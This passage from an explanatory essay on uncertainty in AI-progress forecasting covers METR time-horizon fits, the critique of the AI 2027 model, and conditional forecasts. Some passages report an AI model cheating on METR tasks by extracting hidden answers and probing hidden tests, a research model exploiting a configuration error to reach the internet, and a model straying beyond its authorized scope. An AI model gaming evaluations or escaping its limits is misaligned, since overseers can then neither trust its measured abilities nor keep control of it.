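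Parameter uncertainty can be larger than structural uncertainty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tries 11 other ways to draw the curve that relates a system's success rate to task length. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5, while the ends of METR's published interval differ by a factor of 12, mainly because a different sample of tasks could give a very different result. The paper also tests the curves by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting the system's success on it. The version that predicted best assumes that success falls off equally steeply for every AI system.

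The choice of model matters much more for a projection than for a measurement, because curves that nearly agree within the range of the data can diverge quickly beyond it. Researchers also can't test a forecast for 2027 by holding out some of the existing tasks.

### Who sets the weights

Equal weights are also a choice, and a forecaster could instead give the middle fit 80% of the weight and the other two 10% each. The 80% interval would then narrow to about 190 to 1,110 hours, but about three-quarters of the variance would still come from differences between the fits, because even an unlikely model adds a lot of variance when its forecast is far from the others.

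Ideally, the data would set the weights. Bayes' theorem says how:

p(M | data) ∝ p(M) × p(data | M)

A model gains weight if it assigned the observed data a higher probability than the other models did. If all the models fit the data equally well, the forecaster's initial weights don't change.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's time-horizon results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. The analyst tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time: steady exponential growth in the horizon, two faster-than-exponential curves, and one that levels off. The four scored nearly the same on a standard measure of predictive accuracy, but their forecasts differed greatly, so a reader's prior beliefs determine most of the forecast.

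A METR researcher objected that some of the four curve shapes would probably fit badly if the data went back to 2019. The analyst added the older models, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well. All four fitted poorly around a bend in the trend that a single smooth curve can't match.

METR uses an exponential partly because, as it reports on its tracker, an exponential fitted the data for models released from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It doesn't fit a logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. Without a slowdown, tiny differences in the early data would produce very different estimated ceilings. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the data, but it is little evidence about whether a ceiling exists.

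Forecasters can also base the weights on what they think caused past growth. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the faster pace since 2024 is real but will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by rewarding it for success at tasks. If the horizon grew at the fastest of METR's three rates for half of the 668 days and at the slowest for the other half, it would reach about 530 hours. The middle fit gives a similar figure, 414 hours, but for a different reason, and the two forecasts would diverge soon after 2027.

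### When the right model is missing

A mixture gives no weight to a model that nobody included. In the example, no combination of weights on the three fits gives more than about a 2% chance of a horizon below 60 hours, which was the planning team's slowest scenario. A forecaster who thinks a halt is more likely than that has to add a model in which progress stops.

The lower end of the 80% interval depends heavily on the weight given to that model. If the plateau at 12 hours gets 5% and the three fits share the rest equally, the lower end falls from 104 to about 87 hours. If the plateau gets 15%, it falls to 12 hours. The upper end hardly changes in either case.

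More data doesn't necessarily help, because Bayes' theorem moves weight towards whichever listed model predicts the data best, even if they are all wrong. Suppose growth slowed to a doubling every two years. The fit since 2019 would gain weight as the least wrong of the three, and the mixture would narrow around a forecast that was still much too fast. The ten oil models that missed the 1986 price collapse had a similar defect, since none allowed for the decision that caused it. A forecaster can hold back some probability for models nobody has built, but can't work out how much from the existing models.

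### The critique of the AI 2027 timelines model

AI 2027 came with a quantitative model to forecast when a superhuman coder would be developed, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. Much of it concerns structural assumptions, and the model's intervals did not cover uncertainty about them.

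The simpler of the model's two methods extended METR's trend to calculate when the time horizon would reach a threshold for superhuman coding. It started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, doubling every 4.5 months in the central case. Lifland put the threshold at 10 years of human work, and a colleague put it at a month and a half. They gave somewhat less than half the probability to exponential growth and a similar share to a faster, "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

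If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the time needed for n doublings is

t = T × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

As n grows without limit, t approaches T/α, which is 45 months when T is 4.5 months and α is 0.1. The horizon on this curve therefore becomes infinite less than four years after the start.

T/α doesn't include the starting horizon, so titotal objected that the forecast hardly depended on how capable AI was at the forecast's start. For example, the table shows how long each curve takes to reach Lifland's threshold, assuming that the threshold is 20,000 hours of work and that AI doing AI research adds no extra speed.

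| Starting horizon | Exponential growth | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 seconds | 100 months | 41 months |

Making AI 60 times less capable at the start delays the exponential forecast by more than two years and the superexponential one by less than four months. This shows that the superexponential forecast depends mainly on T and α, although a defender could reply that the comparison is artificial because an AI system with a 15-second horizon would probably not be on the same curve.

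The forecasters gave T a wide distribution but fixed α at 10%, so the published intervals left out uncertainty about α. With α at 5%, the curve takes 51 months to go from 15 minutes to the threshold, and with α at 15% it takes 28 months. The caption of a graph that the team circulated gave α as 15%.

titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data. One was the superexponential curve, and the other was an alternative that speeds up more gently. Both had three adjustable numbers, and they fitted about equally well. By 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second gave a few months. In a further exercise, titotal drew six curves with a plausible story for each, and they put the arrival of superhuman coders anywhere from within a year to never. titotal endorsed none of them.

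Other objections concerned how the model worked. Even the "exponential" version grew faster than an exponential, because the forecasters added a speed-up from AI helping with AI research. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards to 2022, it implied that AI research had since become about two-thirds faster, while one of the forecasters had estimated a speed-up of 3 to 30%. In the second method, which they preferred, the forecasters fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores but put their own estimates into the simulation.

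### The replies

Lifland and his colleagues paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. Several months later, they published a long reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They corrected all the mistakes the two critics had found in the trend-extension method and made a few improvements of their own. With Lifland's inputs, these changes moved the method's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. A bug titotal had found in the calculation of the research speed-up accounted for nine months of the delay and most of the poor match with the past.

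A coding mistake can move a forecast as far as parameter or structural uncertainty can, though it is neither in the usual sense. The team points out that such errors are common in a young field. They think some important inputs to Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an earlier model of AI automation, were badly wrong, and that correcting them would move its median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. This example also shows that changing parameters alone can shift a forecast by a decade.

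The team agreed with titotal that many different lines fit the data. Lifland also accepted that the choice of superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's gentler alternative less plausible. In the long reply, the team defended faster-than-exponential growth and said that they should have given it more than 45%. Their claim is about how the horizon grows with effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. They give two main arguments:

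- An AI system much more capable than people would do better than they do at tasks of every length, so its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so the horizon would have to grow faster than that at some point.
- Long tasks depend more on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. Once a system has those skills, moving from tasks of 1,000 years to tasks of 2,000 years should be easier than moving from one minute to two.

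titotal had already questioned both. METR scores a system on whether it succeeds, not on whether it beats a person, so a system that failed more often on longer tasks would still have a finite horizon. Long tasks may also be harder to learn, because the internet has far more examples and tutorials for short ones. The first argument has another gap. Even if the horizon must eventually grow faster than an exponential, this doesn't say when the change begins, or that each doubling shortens by 10%.

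Lifland's revised model, which appeared around the time of the critique, partly addressed this by giving α a distribution and letting faster growth begin at a later, randomly chosen horizon. This turns part of the structural uncertainty into parameter uncertainty. If α can be zero, exponential growth is one case of a more general model, and a simulation can include it by drawing different values of α. But the general model still has a particular form, and titotal saw little justification for the delayed start. Lifland replied that the case for faster growth is much stronger at very long horizons than at short ones.

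The two sides disagreed most about what to do with such a model. titotal thought people should not base important decisions on models without strong theoretical support or a good match with data. The team replied that people can't avoid relying on some view of the future. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is betting on how soon AI might replace lawyers, whether or not they write down a probability. The team would rather combine a flawed model with intuition than use intuition alone.

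Other readers mostly valued the critique but disagreed with some of its conclusions. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal in several places demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* praises the technical work but finds titotal much more confident about the philosophical conclusions than about the timelines. The AI 2027 team and titotal agree that people should look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The team adds that following this advice also requires probabilities, because the plans have to cover short timelines without treating every year of the next thousand as equally likely.

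### Later models

In December 2025 the team replaced both methods with a single model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had. A significant part of the difference arose because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The team had also become more confident in superexponential growth, which by itself would have made the forecast earlier.

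The change of model therefore moved the forecast at least twice as far as Kokotajlo's early 2026 revision, which moved his own median for a similar milestone about a year and a half earlier. The two shifts went in opposite directions, which makes it hard to tell from the published dates alone whether the team had learned something about AI or about its model.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) deliberately assumes no superexponential growth in time horizons, and in its model AI never automates quite all of AI research. Its date of about 2032 suggests that someone can reject superexponential growth, the assumption titotal mainly criticizes, and still expect near-complete automation within several years. The model doesn't independently confirm the AI Futures Project's dates, though, since the two models forecast different milestones and both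 assume that automation speeds up research.

### Disagreement about the starting point

Models of AI progress also use a measurement of current AI capabilities as an input, and that measurement depends on assumptions too. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. It extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer in one task, and used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests in another. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

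| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The standard method's interval excludes both other estimates, just as the interval for the middle doubling time did. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the interval became very wide.

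METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other test scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far ahead of competing models. A forecaster who used the trend to choose one of the three figures could not then use that figure as evidence for the trend.

If the horizon doubled every 130.8 days from the date of METR's report, a starting value of 11.3 hours would grow to about 210 hours by the end of 2027, 71 hours to about 1,330, and 270 hours to over 5,000. The highest result is 24 times the lowest, even though all three use the same doubling time. This difference is larger than the one between METR's three fits in the earlier example.

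Errors in the human times matter less but are easy to overlook. In its note on modelling assumptions, METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times the task's true length. For the rough correction mentioned earlier, the researcher added more such errors at random, observed how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizon without errors. This lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Starting the earlier projection from the lower estimate would reduce its middle figure from 414 hours to about 263.

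Time horizon estimates also depend on how the horizon is defined. An 80% horizon could mean the task length at which a system completes a task of typical difficulty 80% of the time, or the length at which it completes 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks. The second is shorter because some tasks are far harder for AI than their length suggests. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes the data and gets about 110 minutes under the first definition and 5 minutes under the second for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5. METR's own method gave 42 minutes. A METR statistician who built a similar model got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading systems.

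A large difference in level can still have a modest effect on dates if growth is fast. Assuming superexponential growth, the same reanalysis gives an average date for reaching an 80% horizon of 125 years of June 2030 under the first definition and April 2031 under the second. The effect on a forecast for a fixed date is much larger. Answers to a question about the 80% horizon at the end of 2027 could differ by a factor of 20, so the question has to specify the task suite, the definition and the treatment of cheating. It also needs a rule for what happens if METR publishes no estimate, since METR releases only estimates it can stand behind.

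## Conditions, omitted events and unknown unknowns

An event may be missing from a model of AI progress because the modelers deliberately excluded it, as they might a government ban on large training runs, or because they never thought of it. Readers can account for a deliberately excluded event by estimating how likely it is and what would follow. If nobody thought of the event, readers can only allow for the chance that something is missing.

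### Forecasts that assume nobody slows AI down

The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, gives dates on the condition that AI develops "as fast as is technically feasible". The forecasters think this is more informative than guessing how likely various degrees of slowdown are. They admit that they had not been clear about this before. Their supporting documents implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, but the forecasters had not thought much about the question, and some of them assumed that the dates did not. Part of any earlier disagreement between them may therefore have come from answering different questions.

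In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A superhuman AI researcher here means a system so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give it up. The post also calls for an industry-wide pause. If companies took that advice and the milestone came in 2032, the forecast would not have been wrong, because its condition would not have been met.

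The Government Office for Science makes a narrower exclusion. Its scenarios leave out policy responses by the UK government, but other governments can act, and international cooperation is one of the six uncertainties. A British government would almost certainly respond to the heavy job losses in the Transformation Economy scenario, so those losses are not an estimate of what would happen. British policy could make the outcome better or worse, while a slowdown in AI development should only make the AI Futures Project's dates later.

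### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Deliberate slowdowns had already happened on a small scale. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

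In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. By 19 November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI #195* listed among that week's new models. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could delay the best publicly available system without delaying the best system inside the company, so its effect on a forecast depends on which system the forecast is about.

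Pauses this short hardly affect a forecast for the end of 2027. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and would otherwise reach 500 hours. If all progress stopped for 11 days, it would reach about 470 hours. A six-month stop would reduce it to about 160 hours, and a one-year stop to about 50. That last figure is below the 80% interval of 100 to 2,500 hours that the forecaster gave in the opening example. These figures overstate the effect of OpenAI's own pauses, because its competitors did not have to stop.

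Whether a pause breaks the condition also depends on the wording. An 11-day pause is deliberate but hardly substantial, so it arguably breaks the August condition but not the November one. A forecaster whose dates turn out too early could use any such pause as an excuse. The forecaster could prevent this by defining the condition in advance, for example as "none of the three leading companies stops its main training runs for more than 60 days."

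### From a conditional to an unconditional forecast

An unconditional forecast is a weighted average of what happens if the condition holds and what happens if it fails. If C is the condition and T is the year a milestone arrives, the probability that it arrives by year t is

P(T ≤ t) = P(C) × P(T ≤ t | C) + P(not C) × P(T ≤ t | not C)

In the invented example below, there is a 60% chance that nobody substantially slows AI down. The median date for superintelligence is 2030 without a slowdown and 2040 with one, the same years as in the AI Futures Project's AI 2040.

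| Superintelligence arrives by the end of | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody slows AI down | 10% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| If there is a slowdown | 2% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 75% |
| Unconditional forecast | 7% | 34% | 60% | 74% | 87% |

Removing the condition moves the median from 2030 to about 2033 and the upper end of the 80% interval from 2040 to some time after 2050. If the chance of a slowdown were 20% instead of 40%, the upper end would be about 2049. The lower end moves by only a few months, because a slowdown has little time to affect the earliest dates.

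A reader can put limits on the unconditional probability of an AI milestone without knowing how fast AI would develop after a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues give chances of 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 if nobody slows it down. With 50% as a middle figure and an assumed 20% chance of a slowdown, the unconditional probability would be 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, if a slowdown ruled out arrival before 2028, and 50% if it made no difference.

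The formula gives the wrong answer, however, if a forecaster estimates how fast AI could develop rather than how fast it would develop in futures where nobody intervenes. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and the milestone arrives by 2028 only if progress is fast and governments do not intervene. They intervene in 80% of the fast futures and in none of the slow ones, so 60% of all futures have no intervention. A forecaster who considers only technical feasibility gives the milestone a 50% chance. Multiplying that by 60% gives 30%, but the correct answer is 10%, because progress is slow in most of the futures without intervention.

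This is a realistic problem, because fast progress leads people to call for a pause. In his November post *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz notes that AI companies or governments could act together to limit the pace, which would lengthen the forecast timelines. In December, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published a second essay on pacing AI development. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that the essay sets out what Amodei wants from AI legislation and describes steps Anthropic has already taken on its own. The proposal makes a near-zero probability of a slowdown harder to defend, although it comes from only one company's head and isn't itself a slowdown.

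### When the model itself may be wrong

Even an unconditional forecast depends on its reasoning being sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that when an expert calculates the probability of an event, the result is the probability of the event given that the expert's argument is correct. The theory could be false, the model could represent the problem badly, or the arithmetic could contain a mistake.

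They were writing about very unlikely disasters and used estimates of the risk from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. If A means that the argument is sound and X is the disaster, then

P(X) = P(A) × P(X | A) + P(not A) × P(X | not A)

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies the argument to how courts assess risky experiments, notes that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the reasoning behind such a figure is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The total probability of disaster is then about one in a billion, nearly all of it from the chance of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would barely change the total.

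The same formula works for forecast intervals if X means that the outcome falls inside the interval. Suppose an 80% interval really does have an 80% chance of containing the outcome if the model is sound, but only a 40% chance if the model fails, and the chance of failure is 25%. The overall coverage is

0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%

To bring coverage back to 80%, the forecaster has to use a wider interval from the same model. If coverage stays at 40% when the model fails, the forecaster needs about the model's 93% interval, because (80% − 10%) / 0.75 ≈ 93%. The table shows how quickly the required interval widens.

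| Chance that the model fails | Coverage of its 80% interval | Model interval needed for 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 84% |
| 25% | 70% | 93% |
| 50% | 60% | None is wide enough |

For the forecaster in the opening example, the 93% interval runs from about 50 to 5,000 hours. This is slightly wider than necessary, because a wider interval also includes more of the outcomes that occur when the model fails. If the logarithms of those outcomes follow a normal curve with the same median as the model's but 2.4 times the spread, coverage after a failure still starts at 40% but rises as the interval widens. The model's 90% interval, about 63 to 3,950 hours, is then enough.

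Averaging several known models accounts for their disagreement but not for a flaw they all share. For example, the AI Futures Project writes in a footnote to the August update that until recently its model ignored the time needed to retrain AI systems with new algorithms. Including that time somewhat slowed the predicted move from automated research to superintelligence. Retraining time was an unknown unknown for the forecasters until somebody noticed it and they could estimate it. They add that there may be similar things they "haven't thought of yet".

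### A surprise in the other direction

Within three months of the August model, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November, even with the most aggressive forecaster's inputs.

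Events with a 4% chance sometimes happen, but the speed-up can also be evidence that the model is unsound. Suppose someone had thought in August that the model had a 25% chance of being unsound, and that such a speed-up had a 20% chance of happening if it was unsound and a 4% chance if it was sound. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the model is unsound, given the speed-up, is (0.25 × 0.20) / (0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.04) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.03), or about 63%.

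Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions. One of their new forecasts keeps the model but discards every simulated future that doesn't match the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May makes the date later. This use of the new evidence is sensible if the model is sound, but the model's earlier error is a reason to doubt that. The forecasters' simpler extrapolations, which don't depend on the full model, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

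Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts most of METR's findings but points out that they concern the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project's model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything as one more research milestone. People with later forecasts often think that step requires data from fields outside AI research, which may be slow to collect. METR's report is not evidence against their view.

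In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasters have overestimated progress. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in real work. From June to October, the length of research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Completing real tasks and speeding up research at another company are different measures, so both results could be accurate. A forecaster who takes both seriously has reason to widen an interval at both ends.

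### Ways to make the allowance

Forecasters can allow for what their models omit in several ways. The table applies three of them to the forecaster in the opening example. The settings are invented, and the calculations assume lognormal distributions.

| Method | Setting | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance | The model is certainly sound | 100 to 2,500 hours |
| Widening by past errors | Earlier 80% intervals contained 60% of outcomes | 43 to 5,800 hours |
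| Reserved probability | 10% for outcomes beyond anything the model covers | 68 to 3,700 hours |
| Mixing with a historical distribution | 25% weight on a distribution whose 80% interval is 25 to 10,000 hours | 74 to 3,400 hours |

Forecasters can widen their intervals based on past errors, the method that did well for American energy forecasts. Its advantage is that past errors reflect surprises nobody had imagined at the time. If earlier 80% intervals contained only 60% of outcomes, typical errors were about one and a half times as large as the forecaster believed. The method assumes that future surprises will be about as large as past ones, and it needs a long record from similar forecasts, which AI forecasters don't yet have.

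Reserving probability for omitted outcomes is easiest with scenarios. Someone who gives three scenarios 30%, 50% and 20% can set aside 10% for "none of the above" and scale the three down to 27%, 45% and 18%. This assumes that the forecaster can judge how complete the list is. It also doesn't specify where the missing outcomes lie, so before using the reserve to calculate average costs or benefits, a planner has to decide how much of it belongs to faster progress and how much to a halt.

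To mix the model with a broad historical distribution, a forecaster finds a group of similar past cases, called a reference class, and gives its record some of the weight in the forecast. The cases might be the growth of other technologies or the time that earlier research goals took. This assumes that AI resembles the chosen cases, and different choices can give very different results. If every technology in the class grew more slowly than AI, the mixture will mostly add slow outcomes.

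Ord's proposal in the Forethought essay to mix experts' forecasts is based on a similar idea. Experts from other fields bring evidence and rules of thumb that no one person is well placed to judge. Ord notes that the leading estimates Epoch AI collected in 2023 all had 80% intervals at least 50 years wide, so giving them some weight would widen most narrower forecasts.

### How the AI Futures authors adjust their model

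The AI Futures Project's forecasters use their judgement to adjust their model's results, and publish both the model's output and their overall views. In August, three of them treated the same model differently. The dates below are for the full automation of coding, except that Lifland's earlier forecast is for the slightly stronger superhuman coder.

Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown limitations and mistakes. He had done the same with the AI 2027 model, putting his median in 2030 although the model gave December 2028, and he now thinks the later date looks more accurate. He made a smaller adjustment this time because the new model is better tested and less likely to contain simple errors.

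Brendan Halstead thought the model's probabilities for the milestone, 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, were too confident. He reduced them to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubled the chance that the milestone comes after January 2035. His reasons included unknown unknowns and specific gaps in the model, some of which pointed towards earlier dates.

Halstead built the allowance into the simulation for the later step, from automated coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Because real research may contain stages that the model omits, he gave each simulated future a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum for this step. The minimum affects only the fastest futures, where he expected the omission to matter most.

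Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, became slightly more confident than the model. The model's three ways of setting the date, based on time horizons, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, gave similar answers. But all three rely on the same wider model and on the forecasters' guesses. The team acknowledges that it may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views. It also acknowledges that Lifland saw results from a simpler version before he set his inputs for the programming method. The agreement between the three methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be.

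Judgement lets a forecaster use knowledge that no formula includes, but the forecaster has to be able to tell which way the model is likely to be wrong. Lifland and Halstead both allowed for unknown unknowns by moving their dates later, but the next big surprise was evidence for earlier dates. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The August adjustments were not necessarily mistakes, since the milestone has not arrived and METR's estimate is uncertain. But moving a forecast later allows only for surprises that delay progress. Widening it in both directions would have left more room for the surprise in November.

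### Can a number stand for what nobody has imagined?

The strict objection is that a number for unknown unknowns has no meaning. Nobody can count events that nobody has thought of, so 10% is no better supported than 3% or 30%. Officials who see AI as a case of deep uncertainty refuse to calculate probabilities for a similar reason. A precise-looking allowance could even make readers more confident, because they may think it covers everything that could go wrong.

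There is also a practical objection that a forecaster who can widen an interval without giving a reason can avoid ever being wrong. The interval of 50 to 5,000 hours includes both a halt soon after November 2026 and progress to ten times the median. If the forecaster has good evidence against a halt, a government that could use that evidence can't see it in the wider interval. Ord makes a related point about his own very wide forecast, which he says contains more information than "no idea" when transformative AI will come would suggest. The allowance may also count doubts about the model twice if the forecaster had already widened the inputs to reflect them.

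The reply to the strict objection is that leaving out the allowance sets it to zero. Someone who says a model's 80% interval has an 80% chance of containing the outcome has assumed that the model cannot fail. In the example with a 25% chance of failure, this overstates the coverage by 10 percentage points. Even an inaccurate allowance can improve on zero. If the real chance of failure is above 5%, an estimate of 10% is closer to it than zero is.

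A forecaster can also set the allowance without assigning a probability to any particular unimagined event, because it is an estimate of how often their models or lists turn out to be incomplete. Others can eventually check that estimate. If a forecaster reserves 10% for "none of the above" on each of 50 varied questions, about five outcomes should match nothing on the lists. Fifteen would mean the reserve was too small, and none would mean it was probably too large.

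This only partly answers the practical objection. Errors in AI forecasts tend to be correlated, so 50 questions about the same two years may provide little more evidence than a few. Until the record is longer, a forecaster who widens an interval can at least show the original beside it and state the assumed chance that the model fails. A reader with better evidence can then adjust the widening without discarding the model.
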